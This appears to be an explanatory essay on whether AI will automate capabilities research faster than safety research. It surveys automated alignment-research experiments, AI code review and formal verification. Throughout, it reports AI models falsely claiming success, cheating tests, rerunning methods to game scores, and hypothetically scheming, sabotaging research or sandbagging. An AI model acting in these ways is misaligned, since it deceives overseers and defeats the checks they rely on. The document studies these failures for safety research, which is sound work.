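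Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its model is scheming. Each of ten papers is certain to give a reassuring result if the model is not scheming, and has a 50% chance of giving one if the model is scheming. If the papers are independent, a scheming model has a (1/2)^10 chance, or about 0.1%, of getting ten reassuring results. After ten such results, the probability that the model is scheming is 1/1025, also about 0.1%.

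Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, all ten results are reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. So a scheming model gets ten reassuring results about 10% of the time, and the probability of scheming is about 9%, more than 90 times the earlier figure. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would not bring it below 9%. The overall assessment can be badly wrong even if none of the papers contains a mistake.

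Some shared assumptions are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique, but others are not. The connections between papers can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at the same time. Reading only the few most important papers would simplify the calculation, but the assessment would then depend on who chose them.

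Capabilities researchers also combine results that share assumptions, but they can eventually train the model and see whether its scores improve. If their theory was wrong, they find out and have wasted only some computing time.

### Why AI's mistakes may be harder to spot

People make mistakes in safety research too, so the relevant comparison is between AI's work and theirs. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may miss more of the mistakes when AI does the research.

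Most importantly, training on human approval rewards work that looks right. Reviewers correct the mistakes they notice, so the ones that remain tend to be those they miss. AI also makes mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and reveal to the model that it is being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do.

Agents built on the same model are also likely to share its blind spots, so one agent may not catch another's mistake. Agents produce more work than people can read, and a larger body of evidence can contain more complicated hidden connections. Finally, a method for aligning superintelligence might depend on arguments that people can't follow at all.

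Lermen estimates that ten thousand agents, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, would write roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time could read about 100 million words a day, or one ten-thousandth of that. Reviewers wouldn't need to read everything, just as managers don't read every line that human researchers write. But even if only one token in a hundred mattered, there would still be about a hundred times too much to read. Reviewers would need AI to summarise the rest, and they would need good reason to trust that AI before they could rely on its summaries.

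Models already overstate what they have done. On impossible coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45%, according to the developers' April 2026 reports. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar behaviour in everyday use, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Newer models may be better, since the best ones in Gray Swan's tests rarely cheated on ordinary work.

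Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers can still catch many of these faults fairly easily, but they expect this to become harder as developers give agents work that is more difficult to check. Developers could reduce shared blind spots by having another company's model review the work, though models trained on much the same text may still share some.

### Much safety research is engineering

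Even if the fuzzy parts of safety research are hard to automate, they may take up little of a researcher's time. Leike writes that by January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of the research code for Anthropic's alignment team. It could run standard experiments mostly by itself, and it did most of the reading of model transcripts. Decisions that depended on research taste took up a very small fraction of the team's time.

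The formula for partial automation shows how much this fraction matters. If AI does all engineering 10 times as fast but doesn't help with judgement, a field that used to spend 10% of its time on judgement becomes 5.3 times as fast, while one that used to spend 30% becomes only 2.7 times as fast. If Leike is right about the fraction, the lag from this cause would be small.

Judgement's share of the time will grow, though. In the field where it started at 10%, it now takes up more than half of the remaining time. Judgement is also harder to separate from engineering than the formula assumes. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviour to look for, how to build the scenario and how to read an ambiguous reply. Most of these choices probably matter little, but reviewers can't always tell in advance which ones will matter.

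Leike suggests that agents could compensate for poor research taste by trying many ideas, including ones an experienced researcher would reject, and then repeating the most interesting experiments several times. This should work well for finding examples of bad behaviour, where one good result makes up for many failures. It helps less with deciding whether the evidence as a whole is strong enough to justify releasing a model.

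### Capabilities research needs judgement too

The argument also assumes that capabilities research needs less judgement than safety research. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from a new idea rather than from steadily improving a score.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a measurement has improved. In normal science, they judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether an explanation fits the data, and they can settle many disagreements with new experiments or mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they mostly have to think and argue, and disagreements can last indefinitely.

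Capabilities research includes a lot of number-go-up work and some normal science. Safety research includes both, plus conceptual work. Reducing the rate at which a model cheats is number-go-up work, training a model to fake good behaviour in order to study it is normal science, and working out what could go wrong with a type of AI that doesn't exist yet is conceptual. Carlsmith thinks the experimental parts should be about as hard to automate as biology or physics, and worries mainly about the conceptual parts. But he notes that current models are already decent at philosophy, so even the conceptual parts may be easier to automate than expected.

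Capabilities research may also lose some of its easy feedback. Researchers have to give a model month-long tasks to find out whether it can do a month of work, and METR already struggles to find enough long tasks for the best models. But some measures will remain fast, such as whether a model predicts text better or costs less to run.

Capabilities research and alignment research both need taste. A poor idea for improving capabilities eventually produces a poor model, but researchers may not see an idea for aligning future models fail until those models exist.

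### Wehner's scores for ten research areas

Wehner's *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* is the most explicit attempt to use these considerations to forecast the order in which AI will make ten areas of research 10 times as fast. He scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for easier automation, and took a weighted average.

Feedback quality and how far progress depends on labour rather than computing power each have a weight of 2.5. The balance between engineering and insight has a weight of 1.5, and task length has a weight of 1.0. Companies' incentives (0.5), the risk that a scheming AI would sabotage the work (0.4) and the amount of available data (0.2) have lower weights. The table shows the two heaviest factors and the overall result.

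| Research area | Field | Feedback quality | Depends on labour, not computing power | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (the software around a model) | Capabilities | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and use | Capabilities | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.09 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.22 |
| Training after pretraining | Capabilities | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.93 |
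| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | Safety | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) | Safety | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.53 |
| Pretraining algorithms | Capabilities | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.04 |

Capabilities areas take the top four places and average 6.45, compared with 5.21 for safety. Pretraining algorithms are the exception, because testing them takes enormous amounts of computing power. Alignment theory needs almost no computing power but comes last, because it depends on new insights and progress is very hard to judge.

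These scores are Wehner's estimates, from a project he spent about a week on. He combined his own ratings with those of three chatbots, giving his own about five-eighths of the weight. He describes the result as highly uncertain and sensitive to the weights.

In the published scores, the lead of capabilities areas over safety areas is sensitive to how the factors are weighted. Safety areas average 3.4 on feedback quality and capabilities areas 7.5, but on dependence on labour, safety areas average 8.1 and capabilities areas 4.5. These two factors have the most weight and nearly cancel out, so most of the 1.24-point lead for capabilities comes from the other factors. Doubling the weight on computing power would shrink the lead to about 0.14, while leaving out the risk of scheming would reduce it only to about 0.9.

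Safety research's smaller need for computing power is thus a serious objection to the forecast. If a shortage of chips holds back capabilities research while agents do more of the labour, safety research could speed up just as much or more. METR found no such shortage at Anthropic, which is mild evidence against this, although the analysis isn't public. Safety research could also come to need more computing power. Carlsmith points out that if ordinary pretraining turned out to produce scheming models, researchers would have to experiment with pretraining itself.

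### How automated alignment research could fail

Carlsmith's goal is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He thinks building one is easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, and that it could help with that harder problem. The table lists the main ways he thinks the plan could fail.

| Failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Too little ability | The AI can't do research at the level of top experts |
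| Poor evaluation | The AI flatters its reviewers' biases or cheats on the measure, or reviewers don't know what to make of its work |
| Scheming | The AI sabotages the research or deliberately holds back its best work |
| Too little data | The field is young, with few good examples and few experts to give feedback |
| Too little effort | Nobody does the tedious work of building tools and training for this kind of research |
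| Too little time or investment | A capable and safe AI exists, but developers don't do enough research with it before they build something more dangerous |
| Not enough in principle | No amount of expert-level research would solve the problem |

Carlsmith expects the lasting obstacle to automating alignment research to be getting an AI to do the research well and knowing whether it has, rather than a lack of ability. He thinks an AI able to escape human control would probably also be able to do expert alignment research.

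Reviewers can examine an AI's work or how the AI produced it. Since deliberately hidden faults are harder to catch than honest mistakes, an employer also needs reason to think a programmer is honest. With a human colleague, that reason usually comes from reputation and shared experience. With an AI, researchers would have to study how its behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't, or examine its internal workings. A scheming AI could try to mislead them in both kinds of study.

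Companies have strong reasons to improve evaluation even apart from safety, and the improvements might help safety research. A coding agent that cheats on tests also slows down capabilities research, and companies lose money if their models can't be trusted with business strategy or drug discovery. Carlsmith also expects automated experiments to help with conceptual work. For instance, agents could test many versions of scalable oversight to find out which ones help people judge difficult arguments.

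But the help may come too late. A developer could automate AI research first and turn to biology or philosophy only once its models were far more capable and perhaps more likely to scheme. A developer can also retry a training run ruined by a flaw in capabilities research, but a flaw in a safety assessment may lead it to release a dangerous model. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that people can ultimately evaluate capabilities research by objective measures such as revenue, but can evaluate alignment only by their own fallible judgement.

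### Eight years of work against three

Suppose that automation of safety research lags, so that for two years AI makes capabilities research 4 times as fast as normal and safety research only 1.5 times as fast. Capabilities researchers would complete eight years' worth of work in that time, and safety researchers would complete three. At the same speed, safety researchers would need another three years and four months to reach eight years' worth. To reach it within the two years, the safety field would have to be about 2.7 times as large, even if the extra people were as productive as the existing ones.

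The speeds in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the two fields side by side. The closest thing to a measurement on the safety side is an informal poll of alignment managers at Anthropic in late 2025, which Leike mentions. The managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools, which suggests the tools made a team about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. The tools and how researchers use them have changed a great deal since then.

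The calculation also treats a year of work as equivalent in both fields, but Griffin points out that no such conversion exists. Safety depends on whether researchers solve alignment for models of a given ability before those models exist. Safety research would keep up if eight years of capabilities progress created only three years' worth of new safety problems, but even equal speeds wouldn't be enough if the problems needed an insight that nobody could find.

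Constant speeds are unrealistic too. Better models from capabilities research can help safety researchers, and companies can move people and computing power from one field to the other. Easy problems may also run out sooner in one field. These effects could make the gap smaller or larger, so the five-year difference illustrates how a lag accumulates and is not a forecast.

There might even be no lasting difference in speed, if one jump in ability automated nearly all research at about the same time. Wehner accepts this as a weakness of his forecast. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* similarly assumes, for a rough estimate, that replacing alignment researchers requires the same time horizon as replacing the programmers at an AI project, which a forecasting model sets at 130 years of work. On that assumption, alignment research would be automated around 2031. How much AI speeds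 up the field before then depends partly on whether researchers can split their problems into short pieces, which is harder in theoretical work.

A sudden jump in capability would help more with producing research than with checking it. A developer might have thousands of excellent automated alignment researchers and still not know whether to believe their conclusions. Better judgement would help a great deal, but the developer would need some way to tell whether the jump had included it.

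If AI improves more gradually, the lag may be worst in a middle period, when AI is moderately better than people at much intellectual work. Before then, people still do enough of the research in every field to keep any one field from getting far ahead. After it, an AI far better than people at nearly everything could probably design good measures of safety, and progress in each field would depend mainly on how much computing power that field received. During the middle period, AI could be superhuman at research with good metrics, still mediocre at research without them, and already capable of great harm. The length of that period depends on how soon good judgement follows technical skill, and models have so far improved much faster at technical work.

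## What automated safety research and code review have achieved

According to the lag argument, agents will speed up capabilities research sooner and more than safety research. In two 2026 experiments, researchers at Anthropic gave agents alignment problems to solve. Other studies examined how people and AI check code now that AI writes most of it.

### Ten alignment failures and five agents

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, from August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner built automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and report experiments meant to make models behave as intended. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. Four concerned honesty: deception, unsupported claims, hidden uncertainty, and sycophancy,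 which here means giving in to a user's false belief. The other six were complying with disguised harmful requests, following instructions planted in a document, violating privacy, showing social bias, seeking power and reward hacking.

For each behaviour, a run went like this:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research and wrote a shared summary.
2. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
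3. An AI monitor read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data, copied answers from a stronger model or differed from the description.
4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result.
5. The agent posted its result where the other four could read it, and began again.

The score came from three to five benchmarks for each behaviour. On each benchmark, the program calculated

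share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

and then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks. Suppose a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third. The ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean, the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, is only 43%. If the third benchmark doesn't improve at all, the score is zero. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

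Scores rose for all ten behaviours. The top-scoring method also beat the original model on ten benchmarks, one per behaviour, that the researchers had hidden from the agents. The gains held when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The trained models did better in almost every comparison using Petri, an automated auditing program. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, their methods did not carry over to others.

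### Agents against 28 researchers

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven behaviours, and the research team implemented and scored them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

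An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and a researcher cost $150. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960 plus chip time, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The human researchers submitted a plan and never saw how it performed, whereas the agents could adjust their methods after every score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 methods, so some of its lead is luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score would be about 5 points too high. And on three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general abilities. The hidden benchmark and the Petri audits are better evidence that the methods work, but they don't show how well people would have done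 with the same chance to experiment.

The researchers also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which is less surprising for problems with a large literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed one general approach from earlier research, so the agents were mostly adapting and tuning known techniques.

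A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 runs, or 2.4%, and the researchers excluded those runs. In two-thirds of these cases, the agent reran an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, as the agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval had done. The monitor used the same model as the agents and could share their blind spots, so 2.4% is better treated as a minimum.

### Why the result supports both sides

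The experiment is good evidence that safety research does not have to wait for much better AI. Some safety research consists of trying many training methods and scoring the results, which agents can already do for a few dollars an hour. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents such automation as a way for safety research to keep up with AI that helps build itself.

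But the agents could start only because people had already noticed the ten failures, defined them and built several benchmarks for each. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates running experiments from conceptual work, and counts choosing what to measure as conceptual. He expects AI to take over the experiments first, as a by-product of automating capabilities research, which needs much the same skills. He also warns that if the measures are poor enough, optimising them could produce a worse-aligned model than following researchers' best judgement would.

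In *Athanor* (2026), a capabilities experiment from October, four agents spent 104 hours and about $12,000 training a model with 4 billion weights. They raised its average score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the developer's own trained version. As in the August experiment, the agents worked mainly by combining known methods. So agents can improve a small model's honesty or its abilities by much the same process, as long as the result can be scored automatically. Neither experiment shows that agents are inherently worse at safety research. If they lag there, it would be because less of safety research than of capabilities research has a usable score.

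Slow tests would also limit automated safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner worry that some failures will appear only after a model has worked as an agent for days. If each test took two days instead of half an hour, the number of methods five agents could try in 48 hours would fall from 150 to five. Capabilities researchers also face long tests, but they still have some quick measures.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

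An earlier experiment gave agents a problem closer to the central difficulty of oversight, which is how people could supervise AI that is more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a model with half a billion weights as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. The teacher labelled examples, for instance by judging which of two chat replies was better, and made many mistakes. The agents had to find a way to train the student on these labels without simply teaching it the mistakes. The score was

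performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

where "best accuracy" is what the student achieves when it learns from the right answers. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the best accuracy were 80%, a student at 70% would score 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour including chips. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which helped them fit their methods to the test. Some agents also found shortcuts that ignored the teacher. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, but they caught and disqualified them.

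Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method carried over to new kinds of task, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one idea, which had scored 0.78 on the small models, on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by only 0.5 points, within the range of chance. They suspect their adaptation was too simple, and they tested only this one idea, so the failure is weak evidence about the agents' other methods. Agents in the later experiment had more success with larger models, reducing all ten behaviours together in week-long runs on models with 32 and 72 billion weights.

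People also contributed more to this result than one would guess from the score. The nine agents did much better when people gave each one a different, deliberately vague research direction than when all nine chose freely, because agents that chose freely soon settled on similar ideas. Directions of a few words were enough to prevent that. In the August experiment, with a newer model and a shared survey of the literature, directions from people made no measurable difference.

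Wen and colleagues could still check the agents' work, and understanding and verifying the methods took them far less time than inventing them would have. They expect checking to become harder if developers reward agents only for results, because the methods could become too strange for people to follow. Anthropic likewise suggests that the bottleneck in alignment research may move from having ideas to evaluating them.

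### A company that doubled its output

Most oversight of AI work is the more routine task of reading code before it goes into use. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had ordered a doubling of output with AI in June 2025. Ten months later, active developers were each producing 44.3 pull requests (proposed code changes) a month, up from 21.2, and AI wrote about 90% of them. The researchers attribute at least a 1.5-fold rise to AI but cannot tell how much of the rest it caused.

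The company now had 3.1 times as many changes to review but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and it filled the gap mostly with AI.

| Share of changes that received | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment from a person | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

People reviewed a smaller share of changes, but the total amount of human review rose. For every 100 changes before, there were about 310 afterwards. The number with a written comment from a person rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The typical change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

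Despite this, the share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since developers would probably have undone much more of the AI's work if it had filled the product with obvious faults.

A revert requires more than a fault, though. Somebody has to notice the problem, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of writing a repair. Roughly,

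revert rate = share of changes with a fault × chance that someone finds the fault × chance that they revert the change

A flat revert rate could hide a rise in faults if developers read changes less carefully. For example, if they revert every fault they find, the revert rate is 2% whether 4% of changes are faulty and they find half of them, or 8% are faulty and they find a quarter. A flat rate also gives little information about security holes that nobody has found, or about code that works today but will be hard to change in two years.

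The company's other records are inconclusive. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all changes grew 1.8-fold, but the researchers could not tell whether developers were repairing old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a new feature. That is mildly reassuring, but the records didn't show whether a fix changed the same files as the AI-written code.

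### How many faults AI reviewers catch

How much protection the company lost depends on what its AI reviewers notice, which varies greatly by type of fault. *CR-Bench* (2026) tested four reviewing agents based on GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini. The agents did well on faults in a program's structure and the connections between its parts, although the smaller model soon reached a limit. They caught none of the memory faults, in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of a computer's memory. All four caught a larger share of severe faults than of minor ones, which is better for safety than the reverse.

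The result of zero for memory faults probably reflects the set-up more than a fixed limit of AI. Such faults usually show up when a program runs, and these reviewers read the code rather than running it. Newer models have also come out since.

AI reviewers also report faults that don't exist. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research and practitioners' reports, concludes that AI is better at finding bugs than at fixing them, and worst at establishing which of its findings are real. False alarms use up the human attention that automated review is meant to save. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes have a serious fault, and an AI reviewer catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the sound changes. Someone then has to sort 40 correct warnings from 95 false ones.

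Combining reviewers improves code review. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by McAleese and colleagues in which a person working with an AI critic reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did alone. It also cites a 2025 result on 1,000 pull requests, where merging several AI reviews raised a combined measure of faults caught and false alarms avoided by up to 44%.

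AI reviewers still differ from each other less than human reviewers do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct, so they found real problems that people had missed. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people. Some of this overlap may be because good reviewers all notice the most important flaw. It also fits the concern that AI reviewers share blind spots, which matters at a company where AI both writes and reviews most of the code.

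AI-written tests have a similar weakness. *Vibe Coding* reports that they often run and pass but catch fewer faults than tests written by people. If a company lets AI write the code, the tests and the review, the tests and the review may both miss the same faults in the code.

### Coding skill as a tool of oversight

Much of oversight depends on software, so better coding agents can help with it directly, for example by building evaluations. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent based on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to build tests of other research agents. The agent had to write the tasks, the environment, a reference solution and the grading rules, and revise them over ten rounds. Claude Opus 5, which had not helped build the tests, then attempted the finished versions.

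| Guidance from people | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|
| None, agent chose the subject | 98.0 |
| One sentence, on judging replies to peer reviewers | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and sources, same subject | 65.9 |
| One sentence, on avoiding research ideas that had already failed | 90.7 |
| Detailed instructions and sources, same subject | 84.4 |

A lower score means a harder test, and a test with a near-perfect score can't show what the model is unable to do. The agent could do all of the programming, but without help it chose a test that was too easy. This agrees with METR's experience of evaluations designed by AI, although the first row comes from a single run. Li and colleagues also found that current agents are inadequate at locating reward hacking in research work.

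Auditing tools can turn a vague safety concern into a task for a coding agent. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, using Petri's audits as the score. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is an encouraging sign that a model can help align its successor. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and the agent was optimising the same audit that supplied the final score, so the true gap may be wider than seven points.

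In the weak-to-strong experiment, one agent used interpretability to improve training. It built a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to look for a pattern that separates true from false without using any correct answers. It then gave more weight to training examples on which the probe and the weak teacher agreed. The complete method scored 0.93, though it also had other components. Wen and colleagues did not test whether such a probe would expose a model that was trying to deceive people.

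### Proofs about programs

Unlike a test suite, a formal proof can cover every possible input to a program. Someone first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and Lean or another proof checker verifies it. Formal proof used to be too expensive for most software. According to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), the proof for seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, took years of expert work.

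Agents have made proofs practical for much larger programs. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. One agent wrote the specifications with guidance from people, and a team of other agents found the proofs on its own. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor works.

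Lean checks about 250 lines for each line that people need to check. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) calls this scalable oversight, because a person reads the short statement while a machine verifies the long proof. In principle, the agent that wrote the proof doesn't need to be honest if the checker is sound and the statement is right.

The method works beyond a single, carefully chosen program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries came from a Google project that searches widely used software for faults.

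Proofs are better suited to the software around an AI model than to the model itself. A developer can state exactly which files an agent must not be able to open, and could try to prove that the surrounding program enforces this. But nobody has an equally exact definition of honesty for a model.

### Where a proof stops

A proof shows only that code meets its specification. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how an AI rewrote zlib, a common compression library, in Lean's language and proved a theorem about the result. Leaving out a limit on size, the theorem states that

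decompress(compress(data)) = data

for every possible input. That rules out a great many bugs. On its own, though, the theorem would also be true of a program that returned every file unchanged and never made anything smaller.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent ran 105 million automatic tests against the new library, lean-zip. The agent found no memory faults in the library's own code, an impressive result for software of this kind. It also found two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the code that opens archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. The other was a memory fault in the underlying software that every Lean program relies on. The agent, which could run the program, found the type of fault that CR-Bench's reviewers had missed entirely.

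Proof checkers can be wrong too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed by Lean's developers, that made Lean accept a false proof of the theorem. The false proof fits in a screenshot, while the real formal proof takes 13 million lines. Other groups have written independent versions of Lean's core checker, and a false proof is less likely to get past several of them than past one.

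Specifications are the harder problem, because AI increasingly writes those as well. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, give an example in which an AI had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45. The AI's translation made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the translated statement was provable and Lean would have been correct to accept the proof.

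Such errors are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of its statements, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original, so about a third of the accepted statements were wrong. In another study they cite, AI-written specifications for programs accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of the failures. For Signal, people still have to check that the 26,000 trusted lines express what was intended.

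## What a different order of automation would change

Wehner's scores suggest that AI will speed up most capabilities research before safety research. Wehner describes two possible futures to show why this order matters. In one, AI makes capabilities research 10 times as fast in 2030, and a single year brings as much progress as the decade from 2015 to 2025. Alignment research depends on new ideas and has few clear measures of success, so it speeds up only in 2032. In the other, safety research speeds up in 2030 and solves some of its main problems, and capabilities research follows in 2032.

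If the slower field kept its normal pace for those two years, it would fall 18 years' worth of work behind. The gap would stop growing once both fields moved at 10 times their normal speed, but it wouldn't close by itself.

AI could have the same skills in both of Wehner's futures. In the second, AI can already contribute to many kinds of research in 2030, but capabilities research stays at its old pace because it needs more computing power. A shortage of chips could therefore change which field speeds up first, even if AI still learned to code before anything else.

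### Four other histories

A more radical change would be for AI to learn different skills first. The table compares the real order with four alternatives. In the first three alternatives, AI learns to write reliable software about five years after it masters the work named in the first column. Competition between companies and the growth of computing power stay as they are. "Strong models" are models that could cause a catastrophe if they were misaligned. The pace of research for the real order comes from METR's estimate for Anthropic, and the entries for the alternatives are guesses.

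| What AI automates first | Pace of AI research | Who pays | When outsiders notice | Oversight tools when strong models arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (the real order) | About doubled at one company | Employers of programmers, investors | Late, mostly from companies' own reports | Good for code and proofs, weak on judgement |
| Judgement and forecasting | Perhaps as fast as now | Banks, insurers, intelligence agencies | Governments early, the public late | Good on judgement, slow to build |
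| Physical work | Slower, with more computing power | Manufacturers, care homes, armies | Very early | Experienced inspectors, few technical tools |
| Law, medicine and administration | Slower | Hospitals, law firms, governments | Early | Better methods for judging fuzzy work |
| Everything at about the same pace | Possibly faster than now | Most industries | Early, with less time to act | Balanced, with less time to use them |

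### Judgement before code

An AI that predicted wars, harvests and the results of experiments better than any expert, but couldn't reliably fix a bug, might still speed up AI research a good deal. If decisions about what to study take 20% of a project's time, deciding instantly would make the project only 1.25 times as fast. But if half of a company's experiments aren't worth running and AI could pick those out in advance, the same people and chips would produce twice as many useful results. Together, the two effects would make research 2.5 times as productive. These figures are invented, so it is a coincidence that the result matches Kwa's estimate of how much coding agents have raised the productivity of Anthropic's researchers.

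The main customers for forecasting systems would be organisations that profit from knowing something before others do. A forecast of next month's grain price is worth most to a trader when nobody else has it, so buyers would have a reason to keep the best systems secret. Intelligence agencies would know about them before most voters did.

Such an AI could help with the parts of oversight that people find hardest, such as designing an evaluation or noticing that ten reassuring papers all depend on one doubtful theory. People would still have to write the monitoring software by hand, which would slow the work down.

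However, developers in this history would need a way to score judgement in order to train it. They could score forecasts of grain prices within a month, but the judgements that matter most for safety can't be tested so quickly. If developers could also score those judgements reliably, most of the safety benefit would come from the scoring method rather than the order of automation. Otherwise, they could train an AI to forecast grain prices very well but would have no way to check its opinions about alignment.

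### Robots before programmers

If AI had mastered physical work first, people would still write all the code for AI research. The research would be slower than it is with coding agents but faster than it was before AI, because robots could build data centres and chip factories, and more computing power would allow more experiments. In the formula Cotra uses, which gives researchers' labour and experiments equal weight, four times as much computing power for experiments would double the pace of algorithmic progress, even without coding agents.

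Automation by robots would be easy to notice, because robots work where people can see them and their accidents damage cars and injure people. In many cases, an authority already has the power to stop them. California, for example, could bar Waymo's cars from freeways because it already regulated driving. But when agents take over research inside an AI company, outsiders learn about it mainly from what the company chooses to publish.

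If robots came before strong language models, AI companies would get their money from manufacturers, warehouses, care homes and armies. Most of these buyers would want emergency stops, incident reports and insurance, so governments would have years of practice at inspecting AI products before strong models arrived. That experience would be useful, but an emergency stop doesn't show whether a language model is deceiving its testers. Alignment researchers would have more time, but no coding agents to run their experiments. A misaligned strong model would also arrive when there were already millions of robots it could try to take over.

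### Lawyers, doctors and officials

Law, medicine and administration have customers with a lot of money, but no test suite can score their work. If developers had been forced to start there, they would have needed other ways to judge the work before they could sell much of it, partly because doctors and lawyers who rely on bad advice are liable for the result. These professions have long checked experts who know more than their clients, through second opinions, appeals, audits and clinical trials. Developers might have built AI versions of these checks years before they needed them for alignment. Because software came first, developers could rely on test suites and put off building much of this.

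Outsiders would notice fairly early, because courts and medical boards would receive complaints about the systems and officials would use them every day. Professional bodies could also slow adoption through licensing rules. AI research would gain little beyond faster contracts and building permits.

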